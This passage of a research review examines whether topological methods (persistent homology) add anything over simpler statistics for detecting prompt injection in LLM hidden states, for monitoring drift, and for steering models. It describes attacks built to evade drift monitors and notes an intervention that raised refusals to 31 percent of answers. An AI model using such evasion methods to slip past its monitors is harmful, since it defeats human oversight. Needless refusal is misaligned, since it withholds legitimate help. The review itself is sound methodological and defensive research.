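If two sets of hidden states differ topologically, simpler methods may also be able to tell them apart. The best test of whether topology is needed is to apply those methods to the same data. Fay and colleagues did this for Mistral 7B, using clean prompts and prompts poisoned with a hidden instruction. They compared the accuracy of a classifier based on barcode summaries with that of three linear classifiers trained directly on hidden states: linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression.

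| Layer | Barcodes | LDA | SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.888 | 0.870 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 24 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Fay and colleagues also tried the linear classifiers on states that an autoencoder had compressed to 128 numbers. This usually lowered accuracy, to as low as 0.62 for logistic regression at layer 8. They conclude that barcodes generally outperform the linear methods, particularly in early layers.

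The topological classifier's lead over LDA is tiny. All the linear accuracies are multiples of 1/400, which suggests a test set of 400 states, so an accuracy of 0.995 would mean two mistakes. The larger problem is that the classifiers had different tasks, since the topological one classifies barcodes that each summarise 4,096 states, while the linear ones classify single states.

### Judging one state or a batch

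Suppose a measurement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for clean prompts and 0.1 for poisoned ones. The best rule for a single prompt is to call it poisoned if the measurement is above 0.05. This is right 52 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The mean of n prompts has a standard deviation of only 1/√n, so the same rule applied to the mean has an accuracy of

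Φ(0.1·√n / 2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z.

| Prompts per batch | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% |
| 100 | 69.1% |
| 1,000 | 94.3% |
| 4,096 | 99.9% |

The measurement is equally weak in every row. Only the size of the batch has changed.

A linear classifier can also classify a batch by majority vote over its states. The weakest one Fay and colleagues tested was right on 62 percent of single states. If its mistakes were independent and equally common in both classes, a vote over 100 states would be right about 99 percent of the time, and a vote over 4,096 practically always. Under the same assumptions, a vote over three states using LDA at layer 1 would be wrong less than once in 10,000 batches.

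The comparison therefore gives no reason to think barcodes contain more information than a linear score. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same batches, with a task hard enough that at least one of them fails.

The perfect barcode scores also come from only about 38 test cases per layer, 30 percent of the 128 barcodes. A classifier with a true error rate of 5 percent would get all 38 right about one time in seven, if the cases were independent.

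### Prompts that appear in both training and test

These test cases were not independent either, because the subsamples share examples. The prompts come from the dataset in *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to detect hidden instructions from a model's activations. The test set has 31,134 clean and 31,134 poisoned examples. Drawing 64 subsamples of 4,096 from each class takes 262,144 draws, so each example appears in about eight subsamples. At most seven subsamples per class could have been drawn without overlap.

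Fay and colleagues split the barcode summaries into training and test sets, rather than splitting the prompts. If they drew the subsamples at random, any two from the same class share about 540 prompts. With about 45 training subsamples per class, about 99.8 percent of the prompts used to compute a test barcode would also have been used to compute at least one training barcode.

This overlap probably doesn't explain the perfect scores, because classification at layers 16 and 32 was also perfect with only 30 subsamples of 100 prompts per class. At that size, only about 7 percent of the prompts in a test subsample would also have appeared in training.

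The overlap matters more for estimates of uncertainty. Fay and colleagues describe the subsamples as independent and calculate that 20 of them would have been enough to estimate 39 of their 41 statistics precisely. That calculation measures how well the barcodes describe these particular prompts. A claim about models in general needs an estimate of how much the barcodes would vary with a new collection of prompts, which the calculation can't provide.

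### Different texts in the two classes

The clean and poisoned prompts differ in their source texts as well as in the hidden instruction. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, the clean test examples use texts from HotPotQA, a question-answering dataset whose texts typically have several paragraphs. Most poisoned examples use passages from another dataset, SQuAD, and only those containing one of 250 long jailbreak prompts use HotPotQA. A table in the same paper lists more poisoned HotPotQA examples, so the imbalance may be smaller than described.

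The clean texts are probably also more varied than the poisoned ones. The SQuAD part has only 1,204 entries, so the poisoned examples must reuse them many times. If each clean text appears twice, as in the validation data, there are about 15,600 different clean texts. Length, source and variety could each affect the shape of an activation cloud.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested on longer clean texts to catch a probe that had learned to treat long texts as poisoned. A probe could learn this because a poisoned text in their training data is a clean text with an instruction added. Their linear probe passed this test, with an AUROC above 0.99 on single prompts.

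Fay and colleagues lost this protection because they trained and tested their barcode classifier on the test part alone. The classifier could therefore learn differences between HotPotQA and SQuAD in training and benefit from them in testing. If the states for their linear classifiers came from the same part, these differences could have raised those accuracies too.

The dataset's training split would be a better source for barcodes. It has 418,110 clean examples, each paired with a poisoned one that has the same question and passage. That is enough to draw 64 subsamples per class that share no examples, although a researcher would have to remove any duplicate clean examples. The poisoned texts would still be longer, but adding a harmless sentence of similar length to each clean text would largely fix that.

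Fay and colleagues mainly want to explain the separation, not to beat other methods on accuracy, and they use the classifier to identify which barcode statistics matter. This reasonably answers the objection about batches, but it makes the choice of texts more important, because even a perfect classifier could lead to the wrong explanation if the shapes reflected the two text collections instead of the attack.

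The password experiment largely avoids this problem because it uses the same questions in both conditions. But Mistral departed from the adversarial signature in that experiment, so the better-controlled of the two experiments gives weaker support for a general signature.

Fay and colleagues also found part of the signature with a simpler measurement. They measured how each prompt's state changed after the model read the retrieved text, then averaged the cosine distance between these changes over pairs of prompts. In deeper layers, the average was typically higher for poisoned prompts, although in the middle layers of Llama 3 70B it was lower. The average distance can therefore show greater spread without barcodes, at least in these changes, but it can't give the number of loops.

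A control for their PCA-based measure of local dispersion raises a further question. Two halves of the clean data hardly differed, and neither did two halves of the poisoned data. This makes sampling noise an unlikely explanation for the difference between clean and poisoned data, but it can't rule out an effect of the texts, since the two halves of each class come from the same sources. Two random mixtures of clean and poisoned prompts did differ systematically, which is odd because random halves of one pool should also be alike.

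### Detecting drift in streams of text

Contests that give every method the same batch are more informative. Two studies ran such contests, though on text embeddings instead of hidden states.

In the 2026 ICML workshop paper *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, Yang compared how well 8 topological and 6 classical measurements detect changes in a stream of texts. Yang used two datasets, two embedding models and five random seeds, and designed three kinds of change that the average embedding would not reveal.

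When the arrangement of the embeddings changed but their centre stayed exactly the same, the Wasserstein distance between H0 barcodes did best, with an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for the best classical method, a kernel test. Classical methods did better when the mix of subtopics changed, and every method detected changes of style only moderately well.

This is evidence that a barcode can beat standard methods on equal terms. But the winning barcode was H0, so the result supports measuring the gaps between neighbouring points and provides little evidence about loops. Changes of subtopic are also much more common in a dialogue than rearrangements around a fixed centre.

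The result may depend on how Yang set up the kernel test. Such a test compares two sets of points, X and Y, by computing

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y),

where x and x′ are points in X, y and y′ are points in Y, and

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)).

The width σ determines which distances the test can tell apart. If σ = 1, pairs at distances 0.1 and 0.2 have kernel values of 0.995 and 0.980, which are nearly the same. If σ = 0.25, the values are 0.923 and 0.726. A common default sets σ to the median distance between points, which can be far too wide to detect a small local change.

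*How fine a change can moments see?* (Kaleche, 2026) shows how much the choice of kernel width can matter. Kaleche decided in advance that topology would win only if it beat the best simpler method at a low false-alarm rate. The data were windows of 200 embeddings of newsgroup posts, which PCA reduced to about nine dimensions. One attack made the texts less diverse, then adjusted the embeddings to restore their original mean and covariance exactly. On this attack, the kernel test had an AUROC of 0.60 with the default width and 1.00 with a width at most a quarter as large.

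The next table gives the share of attacks each method detected in this test, at two rates of false alarms.

| Measurement | Detected at 5% false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms | Time per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcode, first landscape | 6% | 0% | 4.64 ms |
| Barcode, total bar length | 94% | 75% | 4.64 ms |
| Nearest-neighbour distances | 78% | 64% | 0.46 ms |
| Kurtosis | 100% | 100% | 0.04 ms |
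| Distribution of distances from the centre | 100% | 100% | 0.15 ms |
| Kernel test with a suitable width | 100% | 100% | 1.01 ms |

The two barcode rows summarize the same barcodes in different ways. The first landscape is a curve that keeps only the most prominent bar at each scale, so it discards most of the small ones. Using the sum of all the bar lengths instead turned a useless detector into a fairly good one. A poor result for topology may therefore only reflect a poor choice of summary. But a researcher who tries eight summaries and reports the best one will tend to overstate how well topology works.

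Kurtosis, the fastest method, measures how unevenly points are distributed around their centre. It is the average of (d²)², where d² is a point's squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of its own cloud. Kurtosis is 4 for a thin ring and 5.33 for a filled disc, even if the two have the same mean and covariance, so it can distinguish them without computing a loop.

However, it can't detect every hole. Kaleche constructs a thick ring with the same mean, covariance and kurtosis as a filled disc. In samples of 1,200 points, the longest H1 bar was 0.455 for the ring and 0.118 for the disc. Kaleche also proves that b concentric rings can match a shape without holes on every average of products of up to 4b − 2 coordinates, which is ten for three rings. Barcodes could have a clear advantage over such averages if hidden states had holes at several scales, but it is still unknown whether conversations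 produce such holes.

The kernel test was harder to evade. Kaleche optimised an attack to leave the mean, covariance, nearest-neighbour distances and kurtosis unchanged. All the methods based on these quantities did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.64. The barcode landscape scored 0.60, even though the attack had not targeted it. A kernel test with a suitable width still scored 1.00, and an attack that also targeted the kernel test failed to evade it. In that experiment, total bar length, the better barcode summary, scored 0.55.

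The comparison somewhat favored the kernel test, because the best width depends on the size of the change, which someone monitoring a model wouldn't know in advance. Barcodes avoid this problem because they cover all scales at once. But running the kernel test with several widths would solve most of it, and kurtosis doesn't require a width.

Barcodes took 116 times as long to compute as kurtosis, but still less than five milliseconds. Yang reports 37 to 45 milliseconds per window. Either would be negligible next to the time a model takes to write a reply, so speed is a weaker objection to topology than it may seem. The clouds of 4,096 states that Fay and colleagues used take much longer, at about 37 seconds per barcode on a data-centre graphics processor.

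### A signal that lasts longer than the averages

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* provides the best evidence that topology adds something for hidden states. Malhotra and colleagues compared the change in H1 barcodes during fine-tuning with three simpler measurements on the same states: the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between its points. All of them rose in the early burst. In Gemma, trained to be harmless, the movement of the centre and the change in variance were back near their minimum by about step 35, while the H1 measure remained elevated. Phi-3-mini showed a similar difference.

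Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the barcodes are not redundant with the centre and spread. That conclusion is correct but limited, and a small example shows how barcodes can add information. Suppose four states lie on a line at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and training moves them to −2.83, −1.41, 1.41 and 2.83. The mean and variance don't change, and the average distance between points falls only from 3.33 to 3.30. But the three finite H0 bars, which all had length 2, now have lengths 1.41, 1.41 and 2.83. Of these measures, only the barcode makes it obvious that the states have formed two pairs.

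However, the three simpler measurements are all averages over the cloud, so opposite movements can cancel out. The prompts were the same at every checkpoint, so the researchers could also have averaged the distance each prompt's state moved. In the example, the states move by 0.17, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.17, so this measurement detects the change too.

This missing baseline matters because the H1 measure might stay high if loops are still forming and breaking, or if many states are still moving slightly. Both would be real changes, but only the first would justify using topology. Malhotra and colleagues also scaled each curve to its own range, so the plots compare how long the signals last but not how large they are.

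Averaging each state's movement over a conversation would require asking the same questions after every turn, so that states could be matched. A barcode can be computed without this matching, which is a practical advantage, but so can the centre, variance, kurtosis and kernel test.

### Correcting for the size of activations

In *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), Gupta and Shenk found that the length of hidden states grew 10- to 100-fold over the depth of a model. Because bar lengths scale with distances, an apparent topological difference between layers can easily be a difference in the size of their hidden states.

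Gupta and Shenk studied how seven models represent the time horizon of a task, from one day to 500 years. Some prompts stated the horizon explicitly, and others only implied it. At each layer, they computed one barcode for the shortest horizons and one for the longest, then measured the distance between the two barcodes.

When the prompts only implied the horizon, the bottleneck distance between the H0 barcodes fell with depth. In the last third of the layers, it averaged 32 to 64 percent of its value in the first third. When the prompts stated the horizon, the Wasserstein distance between the H1 barcodes peaked 20 to 32 percent of the way through the model and then fell by 37 to 79 percent.

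Growth in the length of the states can't explain these declines, because it would increase the distances between barcodes. Correcting for length would make the declines steeper. For example, if the states have length 10 at an early layer and 100 at a late one, while the distance between the barcodes falls from 2 to 1, the distance divided by the length falls from 0.2 to 0.01.

Other parts of the result are less secure under the same correction. Gupta and Shenk describe the H0 curve for explicit prompts as flat or slightly rising, but a flat curve would fall by a factor of 10 to 100 once corrected. The H1 peak could also move to an earlier layer. Comparing explicit and implicit prompts at a single layer is safer, as long as their states have similar lengths. Over all layers, the H0 bottleneck distance was 1.56 to 5.26 times as large for implicit prompts as for explicit ones.

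The paper's main finding doesn't depend on topology. Gupta and Shenk projected the average state for each horizon onto the direction of a linear probe, and its position along that direction was roughly linear in the logarithm of the time span. Averaged over the layers, the linear fit explained 90.5 to 95.4 percent of the variance, depending on the model. The barcodes also show a difference between explicit and implicit prompts, but the order of the horizons comes from the probe direction.

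They also take the winding of the path through the horizons as a sign that it contains loops. They measure winding by tortuosity, the length of a path divided by the distance between its ends. But a path with one right-angle turn between two equal sides has a tortuosity of 1.41 and no loop, so evidence for a loop has to come from H1.

Reading the same layer at every turn avoids the growth with depth, but the scale could still change between turns. The simplest correction is to divide all the distances in a cloud by their average. Rescaling every state to length 1 is riskier because it can change the cloud's shape. For example, states at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) would all end up at (1, 0).

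### What a topological claim has to withstand

Two clouds need the same number of points, as well as the same scale, for a fair comparison. Suppose 100 conversations reach turn 2 but only 60 reach turn 12. With fewer points, neighbours tend to lie further apart, so H0 bars end later, and there are usually fewer loops, which form at larger scales. This looks much like the signature that Fay and colleagues found under attack, but it would appear even if no model had drifted. Drawing 60 conversations at each turn would prevent it, unless duplicates leave one cloud with fewer distinct points.

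A difference in loops can also come from covariance. The lower loop count under prompt injection rules out a uniform stretch of the cloud, but a stretch in only one direction can change the number of loops. For example, stretching an octagon of radius 1 tenfold along the line through two opposite corners replaces its single H1 bar, of length 1.08, with two bars of length 0.2. The number of loops doubles, even though a covariance matrix can fully describe the stretch.

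Random clouds can test whether covariance explains the difference between the barcodes of different sets of states. For each set, the researcher computes the mean and covariance, draws the same number of random points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, and computes their barcode. If the random clouds differ in the same way as the real ones, covariance is enough to explain the difference. The Gaussian cloud in Malhotra and colleagues' study had the right number of points and dimensions but spread equally in every direction, so it can't test this.

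Kaleche compared loops in text embeddings with loops in random point clouds of matching covariance. In the original 384 dimensions, the two were indistinguishable, with a median p-value of about 0.95. After PCA reduced the data to about eight dimensions, the loops in windows that mixed several topics differed from those in the random clouds, with a median p-value of 0.03. But in a later test with a different embedding model, the median p-values ranged from 0.17 to 0.53 for reductions to between 9 and 50 dimensions. Kaleche warns that this test had little power, so it doesn't show that the loops were accidental.

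Fay and colleagues computed their barcodes in the full space of the hidden states, often with 4,096 dimensions, where accidental loops are a serious concern. Random clouds with the same covariance as their clean and poisoned states would show how much of the lower loop count comes from covariance. Any remaining difference would be much stronger evidence of a change in shape than a perfect classification score.

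Topology might not improve detection over simpler measurements. The most direct test is to train a classifier on each batch's average linear score, spread, kurtosis and kernel test result, then add the barcode summaries. The prompts or conversations in the test batches must not appear in training. If adding the barcodes improves predictions on those batches, they contain useful information that the simpler measurements miss.

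## Whether topology helps to steer a model

Barcodes could help researchers change what a model does, even if they add little to detection. Researchers have used them to choose the examples for computing a steering vector, the layer at which to add it, and the directions that training rewards. The interventions themselves are ordinary, so topology is useful only if it leads to better choices than a simpler rule would.

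### When an average hides two clusters

The usual steering vector is v = m⁺ − m⁻, where m⁺ is the average state for prompts that produce a behaviour and m⁻ the average for prompts that don't. Suppose the first set consists of several clusters, and cluster r has average m_r and contains a share π_r of the prompts. Then

v = π₁(m₁ − m⁻) + π₂(m₂ − m⁻) + …

The vector is a weighted average of the clusters' offsets from m⁻, so offsets that point in different directions partly cancel.

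For example, let m⁻ be (0, 0), and suppose a model refuses for two reasons, with refusals clustered around (1, 3) and (1, −3). The offset from m⁻ to each cluster's center has length 3.16. If the clusters are the same size, v is (1, 0), which has length 1 and points between them. If three quarters of the refusals belong to the first cluster, v is (1, 1.5), and adding it moves a state at (0, 0) away from the second cluster.

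Some real behaviours seem to have this structure. *Curveball Steering* (2026) compared the overall mean difference with the shift that a nonlinear steering method gave each example. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, the distribution of cosine similarities had several peaks. In *MAST* (2026), which steers models that answer questions about images, the directions for different clusters of examples were nearly at right angles to each other in tasks about distance and depth.

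But cancellation can also be useful. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from yes/no questions about traits such as conscientiousness. For each question, they subtracted the model's state after the answer that doesn't fit the trait from its state after the answer that does. The differences formed two clear clusters of 350 each, which reflected only whether the fitting answer was "Yes" or "No". Averaging the differences cancelled this effect of the answer format.

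If the second coordinate in the example records "Yes" or "No", then (1, 0) is the right vector. Using only the first cluster would push the model towards "Yes" as well as towards the trait. The barcode is the same whether the clusters are two kinds of refusal or two answer formats, so it can't show which clusters to separate and which to average.

### Building a vector from selected clusters

Guérand and Nguyen (2026), in *Topological Steering*, use barcodes to decide which clusters to include. Their method has five steps:

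1. Record the last token's state for harmful and harmless prompts, and reduce both sets with the same PCA.
2. Compute a barcode for each set.
3. Match the bars of the two barcodes, and keep the long bars from the harmful set that have no close counterpart in the harmless one.
4. For each bar kept, find the cluster it represents just before that cluster merges with another. Subtract the average of the nearest harmless states from the cluster's average.
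5. Combine these local differences in a weighted sum.

The result is still one vector, which the experimenter adds to the hidden state as in ordinary steering. In the two-cluster example, that vector would again be (1, 0) if the experimenter selected both clusters, weighted them equally and compared them with the same harmless states. The method can improve on the average only by leaving out some prompts, changing the weights or using different harmless states for comparison.

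The run that Guérand and Nguyen report used only H0, so it did not use loops. It gave the selected clusters equal weight, so the bars influenced which clusters entered the sum but not how much each contributed. Since H0 is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, a standard clustering program could have found the same groups, but it would not have matched them against the harmless set.

To compare their vector with the ordinary one, they projected new harmful and harmless prompts onto each and computed

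ρ = (mean harmful projection − mean harmless projection) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of all the projections together. They tested 13 layers in each of six models and reported the layer where the topological vector had the largest lead.

| Model | Ordinary vector | Topological vector | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.499 | 1.249 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.948 | 1.966 | 0.018 |
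| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.981 | 1.987 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.977 | 1.983 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.974 | 1.979 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.972 | 1.974 | 0.001 |

The gains are tiny in five models partly because the score has a ceiling. If the two groups are the same size, with a gap g between their means and a standard deviation w within each, then

ρ = g / √(w² + g²/4),

which can't exceed 2. A score of 1.948 already means that the gap is 8.6 times w, so the ordinary vector separated the groups almost perfectly and left little to improve.

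Gemma is the exception, but its baseline was unusually weak. Even its topological vector scored far lower than the ordinary vector did in the other models. Choosing the layer where the topological vector has the largest lead also favours layers where the ordinary vector does badly. A fairer comparison would use each vector's best layer, chosen on separate data. A positive gain in all six models is weak evidence that topology helps, because the best of 13 noisy differences will usually be positive.

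Better separation doesn't guarantee better steering. Guérand and Nguyen tested behaviour only in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the steered model with the unsteered one, not with a model steered by the ordinary vector. On 104 harmful prompts, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 rated 51.0 percent of the unsteered answers and 69.2 percent of the steered ones unsafe. A second classifier, from the HarmBench test suite, put these figures at 1.0 and 2.9 percent, or one answer and three.

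The vector clearly changed the model's answers, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the two classifiers disagree so much about the unsteered answers. The paper describes the vector as pushing the model towards refusal, so it is puzzling that unsafe answers became more common. Guérand and Nguyen also used these classifiers' results to choose the final configuration, which tends to inflate the reported change. They call the method a proof of concept and say they don't intend it to outperform the best geometric methods.

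There is evidence that steering with a separate direction for each cluster can help, but it comes from ordinary clustering, not topological data analysis. *IDEEA* (2026) groups the states to be corrected into clusters, gives each cluster its own direction, and chooses between the directions according to the current input. This consistently did better than inference-time intervention, an earlier method that applies the same directions to every input. In Llama 2 7B, the earlier method made more answers truthful but raised refusals to 31 percent of all answers, while the cluster-based method largely avoided this problem.

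Leaving out examples whose directions differ from the rest can sometimes help too. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) groups prompt pairs whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7 and averages only the largest group. A pilot test favoured this over the ordinary average for only 6 of 60 combinations of model and concept, and the benefit depended strongly on the model.

### Choosing examples for each question

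Jiang and colleagues use topology to build a different steering vector for each question. They compute a barcode from the question's tokens and reduce it to the same seven numbers they use to recognise ill-posed questions. They then search the training data for questions with similar numbers and take two groups, one for which the model asked for clarification or declined to answer, and one that it answered directly. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' average states.

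The aim is to make the model detect unclear questions. For example, when asked for the date of India's nuclear test at Pokhran, Llama 3.1 8B gave one in 1974. With steering, it replied that India had conducted several tests and asked which one the user meant.

The baseline used a single direction for all questions, restricted to seven neurons. The table shows how often each method produced an acceptable response, meaning one that acknowledged the problem with the question.

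| Model | Question set | Topological selection | Seven-neuron direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AmbigQA | 76.2% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CLAMBER | 57.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | AmbigQA | 35.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | CLAMBER | 36.4% | 23.5% |

These gains are large, although the results varied a lot between runs. For Qwen on AmbigQA, the topological method's standard deviation was 20.8 percentage points. More seriously, the two methods differ in several ways at once, including whether they can change every coordinate of the hidden state or only seven, and whether they use a difference of averages or a principal component. Any of these differences could account for the gains, even if topology contributed nothing.

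Jiang and colleagues don't report three simple controls that would separate the explanations: an ordinary mean difference over all the training questions, the same number of training questions chosen at random, and the training questions whose average hidden states are closest to the new question's.

They report an ablation (a test that removes one component at a time) only for classification. On the yes-or-no task, the score was 78.6 percent with either the three H0 numbers alone or all seven numbers. With nine classes, adding the four H1 numbers raised the score from 36.5 to 39.4 percent and helped in all eight models. Loops therefore contain some information about the kind of problem a question has, but it is unknown whether they help choose a better steering vector.

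The steering test also used only questions that the unsteered model had answered badly. A model that asked for clarification every time would have scored 100 percent, so the results don't show whether steering makes the model ask for clarification even when a request is clear.

### Choosing the layer

Nguyen and colleagues use topology to choose the layers at which they add the ordinary steering vector, unchanged. At each layer, they put the coordinates on a common scale and then subtract one state from the other in every pair of examples. The layer's score is the total length of the finite H0 bars of these differences, which equals the length of the shortest network connecting them. They steer at the layers with the highest scores.

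It is not obvious why this should work. A high score means that the differences vary widely between examples, but Guérand and Nguyen argue that averaging is least suitable when examples disagree. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that if a long gap between two clusters produces the high score, their method could choose exactly the layers where one vector fits neither cluster. They therefore also report the longest bar's share of the score.

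The experiments covered six traits on five models, with steering at one, two or three layers, and measured the probability of the answer that fits the trait. The main score beat LayerNavigator, an existing method based on how well the two kinds of answer separate, in 7 of 15 comparisons and tied in one. A variant that first rescaled every difference to length 1 beat LayerNavigator in 10 and tied in one. Against layers drawn at random from the middle third of the model, the main score won 12 of 15 comparisons and the variant won 13.

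This is reasonable evidence that the score contains useful information about layers, but the largest gains may have a simpler explanation. On Qwen2.5 3B, steering at one layer chosen by the variant gave 71.8 percent, versus 64.3 percent for LayerNavigator. The variant chose the final layer for all six traits, so a rule that always used the final layer would have done equally well on that model.

A method trained on the measured effects of steering did better overall, averaging 81.3 percent compared with 78.9 for the main topological score, but it needs labelled examples and took about twice as long to run. Nguyen and colleagues also searched many topological scores, distances and numbers of layers. The best combinations matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases, and on Qwen2.5 3B they used loops for all six traits. But the researchers picked these combinations after seeing the results,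 and no single score was best throughout.

### Adding topology to training

*Topology-Enhanced Alignment for Large Language Models* (Pan, Xu and Peng, 2026) changes the model's weights instead of its hidden states. It fine-tunes Qwen2.5 7B on example conversations and adds a term to the usual loss. For each batch, it represents every prompt by its average last-layer hidden state and every reference answer by its average input vector. It then computes H0 for all these points together and keeps the connections that join a prompt to an answer, which it calls bridges.

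The extra term for a bridge is

1 − cos(a − p, h − p),

where p is the prompt's point, a is the answer's point at the other end of the bridge, and h is the model's average state over the answer that belongs to that prompt. The term is zero when the model moves from prompt to answer in the direction of the bridge.

A bridge can connect a prompt to another prompt's answer. Suppose two prompts lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and their answers lie at 5 and 6. The shortest network joins the two prompts, the two answers, and the second prompt to the first prompt's answer. The second prompt is therefore connected to the wrong answer, and the first prompt has no bridge. Prompts and answers may well form separate clouds like this, because their points come from opposite ends of the model.

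Pan and colleagues ran the kind of ablation that the steering studies lack, keeping the form of the extra term and changing only how they chose the answer at the other end. A separate model trained on human preferences scored the results. The last column shows how often that model or a language-model judge rated the new model's answer above that of the model trained without the term.

| Answer used in the extra term | Preference score | Win rate |
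|---|---|---|
| No extra term | 64.2 | – |
| Random answer | 64.6 | 50.8% |
| Prompt's own answer | 66.1 | 53.2% |
| Nearest answer | 66.8 | 55.6% |
| Topological bridge | 67.8 | 58.4% |

The nearest answer provides 2.6 points of the 3.6-point gain, and topology adds the other 1.0. This is the most direct evidence so far that topology can improve an intervention, but it comes from a single training run per method. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between training runs, so another run might easily change a difference this small. The topological term also sometimes pulled the model towards a common type of answer when a request was unusual, and made its reply less specific.

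In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues modified direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They added a term that rewards movement from rejected to preferred replies along a direction for the prompt's topic. They call this "topological preference optimization", but the default version computes no barcode. That version raised the score on the benchmark RewardBench from 84.5 to 87.2. A version that used H0 reached 87.4, so topology added only 0.2 points.

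### Better choices or only different ones

Guérand and Nguyen, and Jiang and colleagues, show that topology can select a different subset of examples, but they don't show that the subset is better. The experiments on layers and fine-tuning suggest a modest benefit over some simpler choices. The fine-tuning method and the main results on layers use only H0, so the evidence from them is for measuring how neighbouring points connect. Scores based on loops often did best in the wider search over layers, but Nguyen and colleagues picked those scores afterwards, so this is only weak evidence that loops improve an intervention.

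Unlike the case studies of activation capping, none of these tests followed an intervention over several turns. Pan and colleagues trained on multi-turn conversations but averaged each history into one point, so the "trajectory" in their method runs from a prompt to its answer. The steering studies used single prompts or questions. A fixed topological vector could still reverse its effect in a long conversation, as an ordinary vector did in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. Jiang and colleagues' method could compute a new vector at each turn, but its training examples would still come from single questions.

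## How topology could be tested on whole conversations

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply persistent homology to hidden states across the turns of a dialogue, either to steer a model or to detect drift. Seven searches combining topology with dialogue, persona, jailbreaks, zigzag persistence, vineyards and text embeddings found only related work.

*Dialogue Term Extraction using Transfer Learning and Topological Data Analysis* (2022) and *Local Topology Measures of Contextual Language Model Latent Spaces* (2024) apply topology to dialogues, but to extract terms rather than follow turns. The searches also returned *HalluZig*, *TrajGuard*, and work by Zhang and colleagues and by Ko and Geiping, none of which follows hidden states from turn to turn. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) proposes a zigzag over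 training checkpoints. Searches can miss a very new or unusually worded paper, so someone may already have run the experiment.

A study of whole conversations could build its points in at least three ways.

| Design | One point is | Could detect | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn cloud | one conversation at a given turn | conversations spreading out or splitting into groups | what happens within any single conversation |
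| Token cloud | one token of one reply | a change in how the parts of a reply relate to each other | a shift of the whole reply in one direction |
| Path | one turn or a short run of turns | returns and repeated cycles | whether the model is drifting or recovering |

### One cloud per turn across many conversations

To build turn clouds, a researcher averages the states over each reply at one turn, such as turn 2, across many conversations, then repeats this at turn 12. The simulated conversations of Lu and colleagues are a natural starting point. Each combination of model, simulated user and subject has 100 conversations, so a cloud has at most 100 points, and fewer at late turns because some conversations end early. Lu and colleagues kept every turn that at least ten conversations reached. Ten states are enough for a rough average, but they have only nine finite H0 bars. For comparison,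 Malhotra and colleagues used 250 prompts per condition, and Fay and colleagues drew 4,096 at a time.

Pooling the three simulated users would give 300 conversations per subject, but the users probably write differently, and that alone could create clusters. For each model, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) took three very long conversations, cut each into 100 blocks of ten rounds, and clustered the blocks' text embeddings. Some clusters recurred in several conversations, but overall they reflected lasting differences between conversations rather than stages they all passed through. A long H0 bar in a turn cloud might likewise separate users or topics that differed from the first message. Using the same conversations at both turns reduces this problem because both clouds then contain the initial differences.

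The content of replies also changes with turn number. In Ko and Geiping's debates, a measure of counter-evidence fell between the early and late turns in all six models for which they report it, from 0.189 to 0.003 for Claude Haiku. A change like this could easily produce a topological difference between turns 2 and 12, which is another reason to compare drifted and undrifted conversations at the same turn.

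A hundred conversations of each kind are enough for a simple permutation test. Suppose 100 conversations drifted and 100 did not. The researcher computes the Wasserstein distance between the two barcodes at turn 12, then divides the 200 conversations at random into two new groups of 100 and recomputes the distance, 999 times in all. If nine of the random divisions give a distance at least as large as the real one, then

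p = (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.01.

A permutation test that covers several turns has to shuffle whole conversations between groups. Malhotra and colleagues did the same with training runs, shuffling whole runs between training aims. They first had to repeat the training with other random seeds, because with only one run per aim, every relabelling gives the same total separation.

### One cloud of tokens per reply

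Jiang and colleagues compute a barcode from the tokens of one question, and the same calculation works for a reply. A 300-token reply gives 300 points, from which one barcode is computed, so a conversation yields a sequence of barcodes, one per turn. Of the three designs, only this one could be used to monitor a live conversation from its first reply.

The main problem is reply length. T distinct token states give T − 1 finite H0 bars, whatever the model is doing. The table shows how three H0 summaries change if a reply shrinks from 300 tokens to 100.

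| H0 summary | 300 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Number of finite bars | 299 | 99 |
| Largest possible persistence entropy | 5.70 | 4.60 |
| Share of total length in the five longest bars, if all are equal | 1.7% | 5.1% |

Turns tend to get shorter as a conversation goes on. *SOMA* (2026), which proposes handing later turns to a smaller, cheaper model, found that the average number of tokens per turn fell after the early turns in collections of open-ended chat, medical consultations, bargaining and role-play. A barcode not corrected for turn length would therefore change during many ordinary conversations.

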